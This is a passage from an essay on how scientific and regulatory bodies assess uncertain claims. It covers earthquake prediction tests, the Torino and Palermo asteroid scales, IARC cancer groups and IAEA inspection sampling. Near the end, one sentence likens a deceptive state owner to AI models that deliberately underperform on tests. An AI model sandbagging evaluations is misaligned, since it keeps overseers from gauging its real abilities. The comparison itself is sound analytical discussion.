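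Someone who never raises an alarm has τ = 0 and *n* = 1. A permanent alarm everywhere gives τ = 1 and *n* = 0, which is a perfect record and quite useless. Random alarms fall on the straight line between these points, because alarms over 30% of time and space will catch about 30% of the earthquakes. A skilful method falls below the line. Its score is

H = 1 − *n* − τ

which is the share of earthquakes that it predicted beyond what luck would give.

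Area alone is a poor measure of τ because an alarm over a quiet plain is much less likely to catch an earthquake by chance than an alarm over the same area in Japan. The tester has to weight each place by how often earthquakes of the target size happen there. All random strategies fall on the line only with this weighting, as Molchan and Romashkova (2010) explain in *Earthquake prediction analysis*.

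They used the diagram to assess M8, a warning-pattern method from Keilis-Borok's group. M8 had produced real-time alarms since 1992, each covering a circle more than 1,300 kilometres across. By the end of 2009 it had predicted 10 of 18 earthquakes of magnitude 8.0 to just under 8.5, with about a third of weighted time and space under alarm. The share of earthquakes missed, *n*, was therefore 0.44. With a cautious value of 0.35 for τ, the share under alarm, H is about 0.2. The probability that random alarms would do as well was 3.7% on the main estimate and 6.4% on the cautious one. One more earthquake would have changed the cautious figure to 3.8% if M8 had predicted it, or 9.4% if not.

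There are good reasons to doubt M8 more than these figures alone would justify. M8's rules set no upper limit on magnitude, and Molchan and Romashkova chose one when they already knew the outcomes. Their null hypothesis was a Poisson process, which ignores the clustering of earthquakes. M8's results also became less impressive over time. According to Luen and Stark, its developers reported four successes out of five for 1992 to 1997, with less than a 1% probability of doing that well by luck. But M8 predicted only six of the 14 target earthquakes that Molchan and Romashkova list for 2000 to 2009. Random alarms covering a third of time and space would have caught four or five on average.

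### VAN: signals without fixed terms

The VAN method, named after the Greek scientists Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, uses electrical signals in the ground to predict earthquakes in Greece. The scientists sent telegrams before some of the earthquakes they later counted as successful predictions. By the mid-1990s, other researchers were arguing about whether the method's record was better than chance.

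Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, lists what a method must supply before anyone can evaluate its alarms:

- a quantitative description of the signal that triggers an alarm
- ranges for the time, place and magnitude of the predicted earthquake
- documents for every previous alarm
- a complete list of the earthquakes it predicted
- a complete list of the earthquakes it missed

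He judged that VAN did not meet the first two. The telegrams did not fully specify the predicted earthquakes, so the published statistics relied on subjective decisions made afterwards.

Jackson added three tests of plausibility for methods without a proven statistical record. The signal's location should be reasonably related to the earthquake's location. The signal should be linked in some way to stress or strain in the rock, and it should change during an earthquake as well as before one. He found that VAN met none of the three tests. This criticism is weaker than the one about the lack of fixed terms, because a method that nobody understands could still work, and a fair test would show it.

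In the same debate, the VAN group defended its record with a paper on the basic principles for evaluating a prediction method. Luen and Stark list that paper among the studies that keep the predictions fixed and compare them with random earthquakes, the approach they discredit with their naive rule. They also report that the participants could not agree on how many earthquakes the group had predicted or whether that number was surprising. Kagan and Jackson (1996), in *Statistical Tests of VAN Earthquake Predictions*, add that the two sides disputed whether the group had changed its rules to fit the data.

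### Parkfield: an endorsed forecast that failed

Parkfield, a small settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California, had six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 between 1857 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In 1985 Bakun and his USGS colleague Allan Lindh forecast another by about 1993, with a probability of 95%. NEPEC endorsed the forecast. The earthquake did not come until 28 September 2004.

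Jackson notes that the forecast never rigorously defined the event, and that a success would not have proved much. Under the null hypothesis that earthquakes occur at random, on average once every 22 years, the chance of at least one in a ten-year window is 37%. The forecast put the chance at 95%, so an earthquake on time would have favoured the forecast over the null hypothesis by only 2.6 to 1.

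The quiet decade is stronger evidence. It had a 5% chance under the forecast and a 63% chance under the null hypothesis, a ratio of about 13 to 1 against the forecast. Jackson says only weak conclusions follow from one failure, and he reports that most of the scientists involved adjusted the forecast's parameters and kept the theory. He is right that one failure cannot refute every version of the theory, but 13 to 1 is fairly strong evidence against the version NEPEC endorsed, and the endorsement was a false alarm.

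The 2004 earthquake does not vindicate the forecast. If such earthquakes come at random every 22 years on average, a gap of 38 years or more happens about 18% of the time. The forecast had the place and the size right, but the six earlier earthquakes had already made both easy to predict. Zhuang and Sornette cite the failure of the Parkfield forecast as one reason seismologists now think it too simple to expect each stretch of a fault to produce similar earthquakes at regular intervals.

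### The Collaboratory: forecasts under agreed rules

Kagan and Jackson concluded from the arguments over VAN that seismologists needed a general strategy for evaluating predictions. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) has provided one since 2007. It grew out of a project in California and now has testing centres in several countries. According to the Southern California Earthquake Center's page on CSEP, 442 models are under evaluation.

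*The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) describes how a forecasting experiment works. Modellers and testers first agree on the region, its division into cells, the range of magnitudes, the source of earthquake data and the scoring method. The modellers then submit a complete forecast with nothing left to adjust. If a forecast has to change as new earthquakes happen, the modellers register their code at the testing centre, whose computers produce each update automatically. The centre scores the forecasts against the agreed data, and neither modellers nor testers may reinterpret an earthquake afterwards.

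This is a prospective test, meaning that the prediction and the scoring rule were fixed before the events happened. Researchers often use an easier substitute, in which they fit a model to data up to some past date and then "forecast" the years that followed. Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, warn that the modellers already know what happened in those years and may have built that knowledge into the model without noticing.

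Some researchers state how far their work is from a prospective test. *The 2016 Mw 7.0 Kumamoto Earthquake Sequence, Japan revisited* (2026) examines changes in seismic activity around one large earthquake. It lists what the approach would need before anyone could use it for forecasting: trials on other earthquakes, measured rates of false alarms and misses, automatic real-time testing, and a comparison with Poisson and ETAS models.

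#### What the California forecasts showed

The original California experiment ran from January 2006 to December 2010. Holliday and Rundle call it the first competitive comparison of prospective earthquake forecasts. The experiment divided the state and its surroundings into 7,682 cells, and each forecast gave the expected number of earthquakes in every cell it covered, for each 0.1 step in magnitude from 4.95 up. *Earthquake likelihood model testing* (Schorlemmer, Gerstenberger and colleagues, 2007) sets out the versions of Jackson's three tests that the testers used. They later added separate tests of place and magnitude, because the L test mostly repeated the result of the N test.

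The best forecast of the experiment came from Helmstetter and colleagues, who had mapped the many small earthquakes since 1981 and smoothed the map. Their method needed no theory of when a fault is due to rupture. But Strader and colleagues found that its success only partly lasted. There were 17 main earthquakes from 2006 to 2010 and only 12 from 2011 to 2015. Four of the California forecasts predicted too many for the first period, and eleven, including Helmstetter's, predicted too many for the second. Helmstetter's forecast still had the locations about right.

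Strader and colleagues also tested UCERF2, the forecast behind California's building codes and insurance rates. It passed their tests of earthquake number, location and magnitude in both five-year periods. Helmstetter's forecast was significantly better than UCERF2 over the full ten years, but not over 2011 to 2015 alone, so five years was evidently too short to rank them with confidence. Some other forecasts covered only southern California, where as few as three earthquakes were available to test them between 2011 and 2015.

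Variants of ETAS have almost always been the top models in CSEP's experiments, according to Zhuang and Sornette. They add that no one has yet consistently validated the predictive skill of precursors other than earthquakes, such as electrical signals. Because they account for clustering, ETAS-type models can be hundreds of times better during major aftershock sequences than forecasts that do not change with time, Schorlemmer and colleagues report. The magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan in 2011 made the fixed one-year forecasts there meaningless because its aftershocks dominated the record.

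Officials have used these results. California's later hazard forecast adopted Helmstetter's kind of smoothing, and Italy's civil protection agency uses a combination of models that CSEP has tested. CSEP is much less suited to a prediction like Browning's, which gave one date and came with no code to run. It has planned special experiments for outside forecasts, but if the forecasters don't document their methods, the testers can't rule out hidden bias.

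#### How long a test takes

Suppose someone claims that a method can identify periods when large earthquakes are twice as frequent as usual. To distinguish this from the usual rate, with no more than a 5% chance of error either way, a tester needs to observe the periods it identifies for long enough that about 17 earthquakes would be expected at the usual rate. At Parkfield's rate of one every 22 years, that would take about 370 years.

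Testing the same idea around the world is much faster. Roughly one earthquake a year fell within M8's target range, so 17 years of alarms everywhere would be enough, though alarms over a third of the area would need about 50 years. Pooling regions assumes that the method works equally well in all of them. Schorlemmer and colleagues recommend global tests because they expect that testing theories about large earthquakes on a single region's faults may take decades or centuries.

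## Status scales and the rules for moving a claim

Earthquake forecasts can take decades to test, and people want to know in the meantime how seriously to take a claim. A review body can tell them by giving the claim a status, a published category such as "accepted", "undecided" or a level on a scale. The seismologists' association did this by listing proposed precursors, rejecting them or leaving them undecided.

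A status is only useful if outsiders know what it means and what would change it. The body therefore has to define each level and write down in advance what evidence moves a claim between levels, a rule called a status criterion. There should be criteria for moving a claim down as well as up. Without a rule for lowering a warning, a body may leave it in place too long, or seem to admit a mistake by lowering it. Someone also has to be responsible for making the change. Browning's earthquake prediction had no published status between May and October 1990, and newspaper headlines took its place.

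Asteroid astronomers have taken these rules further than seismologists, partly because of some embarrassing experiences.

### The Torino scale

In March 1998 the International Astronomical Union's announcement service reported that the asteroid 1997 XF11, which is more than a kilometre wide, would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and that a collision was not out of the question. Within a day, astronomers had found the asteroid in photographs from 1990, and the new orbit missed the Earth by nearly a million kilometres. *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002) reports that the first observations had also left open an impact in 2040, with a chance of about 1 in 50,000. The 1990 photographs ruled out that impact as well.

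The union adopted a public scale the following year. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist, had presented it at a workshop in Torino, Italy. Binzel's *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) recommends always reporting the level together with the date of the encounter. The current definitions, as NASA publishes them, amount to this:

| Level | Zone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | No real chance of a collision, or an object too small to matter |
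| 1 | Green | Routine discovery; collision extremely unlikely |
| 2 | Yellow | Somewhat close pass; collision very unlikely |
| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction |
| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision that could devastate a region |
| 5 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation |
| 6 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
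| 7 | Orange | Very close encounter with a large object; unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 8 | Red | Certain collision, local destruction |
| 9 | Red | Certain collision, regional devastation |
| 10 | Red | Certain collision, global climatic catastrophe |

These levels combine the probability of an impact with the damage it would do, so an asteroid does not climb them one at a time. A small asteroid at level 3 cannot reach level 4, however likely the impact becomes. Binzel said that if such an asteroid moved up, it would go straight to level 8 (Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* (2025)).

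The descriptions of levels 1 to 4 all include a warning that further observations will probably return the object to level 0. In December 2004 the asteroid Apophis, about 335 metres wide, reached level 4 with a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. Astronomers then ruled out the impact using images from earlier that year. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's work on near-Earth objects, complained that the public saw NASA predict an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day (Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*). In 2005 astronomers rewrote the descriptions without changing the calculations (Rayl, 2005). They changed "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers" for levels 2 to 4. An object at level 3 or 4 now merits public attention only if the encounter is less than ten years away. Apophis's encounter was more than 24 years away, so it would not have qualified.

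The prediction that objects will return to level 0 has held so far. According to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter February 2025*, about 60 objects had reached level 1 since 1999 and gone no higher, and all of them had dropped to 0. This is weak evidence that the impact probabilities were right. Even if each object had a 0.1% chance of impact, there would be a 94% chance that none of them hit.

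### The Palermo scale

The Torino scale is too coarse for the specialists who decide which asteroids to observe. Chesley and colleagues point out that an impact due in 90 days gets the same level as one due in 90 years, and that two nearly identical cases can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. They proposed a continuous scale, named after Palermo, where an astronomer discovered the first asteroid:

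Palermo value = log₁₀[*P* / (*f* × *T*)], where *f* = 0.03 × *E*^(−0.8)

*P* is the probability of the impact and *T* is the number of years until it would happen. *E* is the energy it would release, in megatons of TNT, and *f* is the expected number of impacts per year with at least that energy, from all asteroids and comets. *f* × *T* is roughly the chance that some other object will hit at least as hard in the meantime. A value of 0 means that the asteroid poses the same risk as this background. A value of −2 means one hundredth of the background risk, and +1 means ten times the background risk.

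Asteroid 2024 YR4, the subject of IAWN's notification in January 2025, had a 3.1% chance of impact at its peak on 18 February. The possible impact was 7.84 years away, and NASA put its energy at 7.7 megatons. So:

*f* = 0.03 × 7.7^(−0.8) = 0.00586 a year, or one impact every 171 years

*f* × *T* = 0.00586 × 7.84 = 0.046

log₁₀(0.031 / 0.046) = −0.17

NASA published −0.18, which matches the unrounded probability of 3.07%, so the difference comes from rounding. ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025) lists −0.20, based on ESA's probability of 2.8%. By either figure, the asteroid posed about two thirds of the background risk.

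The two decimal places suggest more precision than the scale has. At the time, astronomers knew only that the asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres wide. With the same density and speed, a width of 40 metres gives a value of about −0.5, and 90 metres gives +0.3.

The background rate is even less certain. Chesley and colleagues fitted their formula to estimates from 1994, which drew largely on craters on the Moon. In a talk to IAWN, Davide Farnocchia, who calculates asteroid orbits for NASA, put the average interval between impacts of this size at about 5,000 years (Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*). Using that interval instead of 171 years would have raised the asteroid's value to about +1.3, or 20 times the background. The Palermo scale is therefore better for comparing asteroids of similar size than for deciding whether one is more dangerous than the background.

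The two scales can also rank asteroids differently. The asteroid 2002 NT7 had a Palermo value of +0.18 but only reached Torino level 1, while 2024 YR4 reached level 3 with a lower Palermo value. The Torino scale gives more weight to small, likely impacts than to large, unlikely ones. This is reasonable for a public scale, but it means that a higher Torino level does not always indicate a greater expected loss.

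### 2024 YR4 and the 1% threshold

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. It was already getting fainter as it moved away. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the next two months from 36 interviews and about 900 emails.

Three teams calculate the odds of asteroid impacts, each with its own methods: one at NASA, one at ESA, and NEODyS in Italy. Soon after the discovery, all three found a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Their figures differed by less than 20%, but this was enough that the two European teams rated the asteroid at level 1 and NASA's team rated it at level 0. NASA's team moved it to level 1 on 29 December, after new observations.

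The next boundary, at 1%, mattered much more because reaching it would raise the asteroid to level 3 and require both NASA and IAWN to send out notifications. Around 21 January, NASA's estimate was 0.5%, NEODyS's was 0.89% and ESA's was 0.99%. If each team had published its next result, the asteroid might have been at level 3 in Europe and level 1 in the United States.

The teams held technical meetings on 22 and 23 January. They compared how they weighted each measurement, which measurements they rejected, and how they treated timing errors. According to Farnocchia's slides, they accepted minor differences but agreed to cross 1% at the same time. All three did so on 27 January.

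When three teams settle their differences before publishing, as this agreement required, their results are weaker evidence than three results reached separately, because they may share a mistake. The teams limited this problem by keeping their own methods and comparing mainly the data. The agreement could also have delayed a warning, since ESA's estimate of the impact probability was already 0.99%. A delay of a few days would hardly have mattered for an impact almost eight years away, but the same rule would be dangerous for an asteroid due the following week.

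NASA notified other US agencies on the evening of 28 January, and IAWN issued its notice the next day, the first it had ever sent outside an exercise. IAWN's *Potential Impact Notification 2024 YR4* put the chance of a safe pass at almost 99%. The United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs forwarded the information to member states on 30 January.

Under a third threshold, the space agencies' planning group advises starting mission studies if an object more than 50 metres wide has over a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. 2024 YR4, estimated to be about 55 metres wide, seemed to qualify. But on 5 February the group decided it was too early to recommend a mission, and planned to look again around the end of April, when the asteroid would be fading from view. This was sensible because new observations were arriving and waiting had little downside. The decision also shows that the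 planning threshold, unlike the notification threshold, was advice rather than a rule.

The probability kept rising, and on 18 February it reached 3.1% by NASA's calculation, 2.8% by ESA's and 2.3% by NEODyS's. The next day, observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's figure (ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025)). NASA's estimate fell below 1% on 20 February, which returned the asteroid to level 1, and by 23 February it was at level 0.

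IAWN's rules require a new notice when the probability drops below 1%. IAWN kept watching for a few days to make sure the drop would last, then issued its final notification on 24 February. Everyone who had received the warning therefore received the all-clear from the same source. The asteroid still had a roughly 4% chance of hitting the Moon until James Webb Space Telescope observations in February 2026 ruled that out, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

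### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

The estimate doubled in a few weeks and then vanished, which made many people wonder whether the astronomers knew what they were doing. It changed this way because the astronomers had a long, thin region of possible positions for the asteroid on the day of the encounter, rather than a single predicted position, and the Earth lay inside that region. As ESA (2025) explained on the day the estimate peaked, better measurements shrink the region, so the Earth takes up a larger share of it. Once the region no longer includes the Earth, the probability collapses.

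A simplified formula reproduces what happened. Suppose that the best estimate of the asteroid's position lies a distance *d* from the Earth, and that the error along the region follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The probability of an impact is then about

*P* = [*w* / (σ√(2π))] × e^(−*d*²/2σ²)

where *w* is the width of the Earth as a target. This is about 16,700 km for 2024 YR4, somewhat more than the Earth's real diameter because gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise just miss. With NASA's orbit solutions, the formula gives:

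| Date in 2025 | *d* (km) | σ (km) | *P* from the formula | NASA's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | 102,000 | 1,120,000 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 27 January | 7,000 | 535,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 123,000 | 153,000 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 23 February | 268,000 | 69,000 | 0.005% | 0.004% |

While σ is much larger than *d*, halving σ roughly doubles the probability. Once σ is smaller than *d*, the exponential term dominates and the probability drops steeply. The asteroid will pass about 278,000 km from the centre of the Earth. Even if the best estimate had been exactly right from the start, the probability would have risen to about 1.5% before falling.

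ESA called this rise and fall an expected pattern, which is true of asteroids that turn out to pass close by, but nobody knew in December that this one would. For most newly found asteroids, the odds of impact fall without rising first, and the public never hears of them. A sound probability equals the average of the values it might take later, weighted by their likelihood, so an estimate that astronomers expected to rise on average would already be too low. If a sound estimate is 1.3%, for example, the chance that it ever reaches 2.6% is at most one half.

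This rule can be used to check forecasts of how an estimate will change. Borzych describes a simulation by Farnocchia, apparently from mid-January, which gave a 70% chance that the estimate would pass 1%. NASA's estimate on 11 January was 0.16%, so the chance of it reaching 1% could be at most 16%. Either the simulation came later in the month than Borzych suggests, or its result was too high.

The collapse doesn't show that the 3.1% was wrong, either, because about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3.1% should miss. One miss is almost no evidence of whether the method is accurate.

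### What NASA learned from the case

NASA's planetary defence office commissioned Borzych's review of an effort that the office itself had coordinated, so the review's praise for that effort deserves some caution. The review's account of missed opportunities is more convincing, because the office had no reason to exaggerate them.

The biggest missed opportunity was radar, which can measure a nearby asteroid's distance very precisely. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have observed 2024 YR4 until about 29 December, but its operators did not know that the asteroid mattered. According to one of them, Lance Benner, an alert by 28 December would probably have led to a detection. That could have kept the asteroid from reaching even level 1. But nobody was yet sure of its importance then. The larger radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico could have settled the question within a week of the discovery,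 but it had collapsed in 2020.

The review recommends automatic alerts when an object reaches level 1. IAWN tried one in April 2025 for asteroid 2025 FA22, which returned to level 0 within days. Such alerts will mostly be false alarms, but they go to astronomers, who lose at most some telescope time. It makes sense to have a low threshold for telling specialists and a much higher one for telling governments.

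Some of the problems came from the data. About a fifth of the measurements arrived in an old format that couldn't record the observer's margin of error, and some observatories used outdated star catalogues. The orbit teams gave these measurements less weight or left them out. Using two or three telescopes in each period helped to reveal errors specific to one telescope. Having several teams also helped when wildfires closed NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in January, although NASA's own calculations then depended heavily on Farnocchia, who worked from Idaho.

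#### Negative observations

Astronomers also searched old images for the asteroid, since one good position from years earlier could have determined its orbit. They rejected a supposed sighting from 2018 because the asteroid would have been far too faint for the telescope to detect. A false match would have been worse than none because it could have made the calculated orbit wrong.

If the asteroid was on course to hit the Earth in 2032, it must have been in a particular part of the sky on certain earlier dates. An old image of that area with no asteroid in it, called a negative observation, could therefore rule out the impact. But the asteroid might be missing from the image because it was too faint, it was hidden by a star's glare, or someone had miscalculated where to look. Astronomers who missed such an error could wrongly rule out the impact.

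Both Borzych and Farnocchia advise using negative observations only as a last resort. Borzych would wait until the asteroid is no longer observable and then follow a written protocol, and Farnocchia wants other experts to review the analysis. A failed test of an AI model poses the same difficulty, but astronomers can at least calculate how bright the asteroid should have been.

### IARC: a scale for evidence

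Some scales grade the strength of the evidence and give no probability of harm. The best known belongs to the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. IARC convenes outside scientists to rate the evidence from studies of people, from animal experiments and from research into how a substance affects cells. Written rules then turn these ratings into a group:

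| Group | Meaning | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence from studies of people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence of a mechanism |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One of the three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Evidence too weak for the other groups |

IARC's groups describe hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer at all, rather than risk, which also depends on how strong the effect is and how much of the substance people encounter. When IARC put processed meat in Group 1 in 2015, many people concluded that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes, which are in the same group. But IARC quoted estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat, compared with about a million from tobacco.

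In July 2023 IARC placed the sweetener aspartame in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". On the same day, a separate international committee on food additives left the acceptable daily intake unchanged at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The decisions were compatible because IARC had judged whether aspartame might cause cancer, while the committee had judged how much people could safely consume. But anyone who heard only IARC's label could not tell that normal consumption gave little reason for concern.

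IARC can lower a classification only by reviewing the agent again. It put coffee in Group 2B in 1991 because of a possible link to bladder cancer, and moved it to Group 3 in 2016. Group 3 means only that the evidence does not support a classification, not that the agent is safe. IARC once had a Group 4 for agents that probably do not cause cancer, but it contained a single chemical, and IARC abolished it in 2019. The scale therefore records evidence of a hazard much better than evidence of safety.

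### New elements and the withdrawn claim of 1999

The international unions of chemists and physicists use a simpler scale for the discovery of a new element, with only two statuses, recognised and not yet recognised. The unions published joint criteria in 1991, after long disputes between American, Soviet and German laboratories over who had discovered which elements. Claimants must show beyond reasonable doubt that a nucleus with a new number of protons existed for at least 10^−14 seconds, roughly the time it needs to acquire electrons. The unions expect confirmation, preferably from another laboratory, but may accept exceptionally good data without it.

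In June 1999 the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California announced that it had made element 118. Its physicists had fired krypton at lead and reported three chains of radioactive decay, each apparently beginning with an atom of the new element. Laboratories in Germany, France and Japan could not reproduce the result, and neither could Berkeley. The group then rechecked its original data, could not find the chains, and withdrew the claim in 2001. The laboratory later concluded that one member of the team had fabricated the data, which he denied.

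The unions had not recognised the discovery, so they had nothing to withdraw. Journal reviewers had accepted the same claim, since they had no easy way to detect invented data. Other laboratories could expose the problem by repeating the experiment, but confirmation is slow. A Russian-American team began its own experiments on element 118 in 2002, and the unions recognised the team's discovery at the end of 2015.

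### Matching the scale to the claim

A probability scale suits a dated event when reviewers have a well-tested model and can expect more measurements before the date. Asteroid impacts meet both conditions. Browning's predicted earthquake did not, and placing his 50% on a numerical scale would have made it look more credible than it was. California's estimate for the 2016 earthquake swarm falls in between, because it had a scientific basis but a range so wide that it could have covered several levels of a scale.

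A general claim, such as that a chemical causes cancer or that changes in well water precede earthquakes, does not come true or fail on a particular date. Grading the evidence, as IARC does, works better for such claims. The body should publish the likely size of the effect next to the grade, because people will otherwise read the grade as a measure of danger.

A claim that something exists, such as a new element, depends mainly on whether others can reproduce the demonstration. The same applies to a claim that an AI model has passed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its developer must act. The downgrade rule should also differ from the one for asteroids, whose levels routinely fall as measurements improve. A properly demonstrated capability should lose its status only if the evidence turns out to be faulty or what was tested has changed.

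The unions could wait 13 years to recognize element 118 because nobody was in danger in the meantime. If a body says nothing about a claimed dangerous capability until a second laboratory confirms it, the body may well miss a real threat. It would do better with an intermediate status, such as "credible but unconfirmed", that comes with a fixed date for the next review and precautions that are easy to reverse.

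## Reviewing capabilities that may be hidden: weapons inspection

Unlike an asteroid, a government with a secret weapons programme can react to being watched. It can move equipment before inspectors arrive, falsify its records or refuse to let them in. If inspectors find nothing, the government may have no such programme, or it may have hidden it well.

A government may hide weapons that it has, which makes a clean inspection less reassuring. It may also want others to think it has weapons that it lacks, because its neighbours might then be afraid to attack. Suspicious behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of weapons, since a state with nothing to hide may behave the same way.

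### What the IAEA concludes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. Most states without nuclear weapons have signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which obliges them to declare their nuclear material and let inspectors verify the declarations. Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state.

The weaker conclusion is that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Inspectors reach it by comparing the state's accounts with what they count and measure. This conclusion does not cover material the state never declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement in the 1980s, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been running a large, undeclared programme to enrich uranium.

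The IAEA responded with the additional protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For a state with both agreements in force, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, its staff must first have found no indications of three things:

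- diversion of declared material
- undeclared production or processing at declared sites
- undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country

The broader conclusion rests on a wide search that found no sign of a problem, although it sounds like proof that no problem exists. According to the glossary, absolute assurance is impossible.

Of the 137 states with both agreements in force for 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75, including Morocco for the first time, and the weaker one for 61. A state can miss the broader conclusion without being under suspicion. For example, the EU noted with regret that Ukraine, which is at war, had again not received it for 2025. The IAEA can also decline to draw any conclusion. Some states with little nuclear material have an old form of agreement that suspends most inspections, and the IAEA says this seriously limits its ability to reach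 a credible conclusion about them.

### Significant quantities and deadlines

Inspectors can't account for every gram, so they plan around a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon:

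| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built the factories and tested the rest of the weapon. The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on them so that inspectors can discover a diversion before the state finishes converting the material. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center notes that the IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material. This saves effort, but if that conclusion is wrong, it could also weaken the inspections that might have exposed the mistake.

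Large plants are hard to check because nobody can measure tonnes of powder or liquid exactly. For a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1%. If the plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two inventories, that is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. If inspectors set the alarm threshold so that measurement error causes a false alarm no more than 1% of the time, they would have only about a 9% chance of detecting an 8 kg theft from the accounts. This is one reason the IAEA also uses cameras, seals and unannounced visits.

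In Iran, the IAEA has missed its deadlines by more than a year. Iran stopped inspections of its main nuclear sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. At 60% enrichment, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. Converting it would take weeks. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let inspectors in.

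The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The IAEA has withdrawn its assurance but has not accused Iran of diversion, since the uranium may still be under the bombed buildings. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack, and it accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes. The argument is self-serving, but attacks have twice followed IAEA findings, so other governments may also come to see inspections as dangerous.

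### How much a clean inspection proves

Suppose that a store holds *N* sealed containers, that the owner has secretly emptied *d* of them, and that inspectors open *n* chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one empty container is

1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* containers from *N*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no empty containers. With 100 containers, 5 of them empty and 20 opened, it is

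C(95, 20) / C(100, 20) = (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.32

The inspectors therefore have about a 68% chance of catching the owner after opening only a fifth of the containers.

The IAEA sets *d* from the significant quantity. If each container should hold 1.6 kg of plutonium, a thief needs to empty five to get 8 kg. The agency then finds the number to check with a simpler formula that gives nearly the same answer:

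*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*)), rounded up

Here *β* is the risk the agency will accept of missing the theft. The agency usually aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detecting it.

A clean result should reduce suspicion without removing it. Suppose that the inspectors thought there was a 50% chance that the owner had emptied five containers. By Bayes' rule, a clean sample of 20 lowers that to

0.5 × 0.32 / (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 1) = 24%

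The 1 is there because an honest owner always passes. Other sample sizes give:

| Containers opened | Chance of catching a cheat | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (IAEA's 20% target) | 23% | 43% |
| 13 (50% target) | 51% | 33% |
| 20 | 68% | 24% |
| 37 (90% target) | 91% | 9% |

The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose containers at random and recognise any tampered container they open. An owner who knows which containers they will open can empty others. If their instruments detect tampering only half the time, inspectors who open 20 containers catch the cheat 41% of the time, and a clean result lowers the suspicion only to 37%. The owner could also take 80 grams from each of the 100 containers instead of emptying five. Every container would then be only 5% short, and the inspectors would need a much more precise instrument. Evaluators of AI have a similar difficulty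 with models that underperform on tests.

The most serious problem is that the plutonium may never have been in the store. If a cheating owner keeps it in an undeclared building, the store looks the same whether the owner is cheating or not. The suspicion should then stay at 50%, however many containers the inspectors open. If a cheating owner is equally likely to use the store or another building, a clean sample of 20 lowers the suspicion to 40%, and opening all 100 would lower it only to 33%. To learn more, the inspectors have to look elsewhere, which is why the additional protocol matters more than a larger sample.

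### Iraq, 2002–2003

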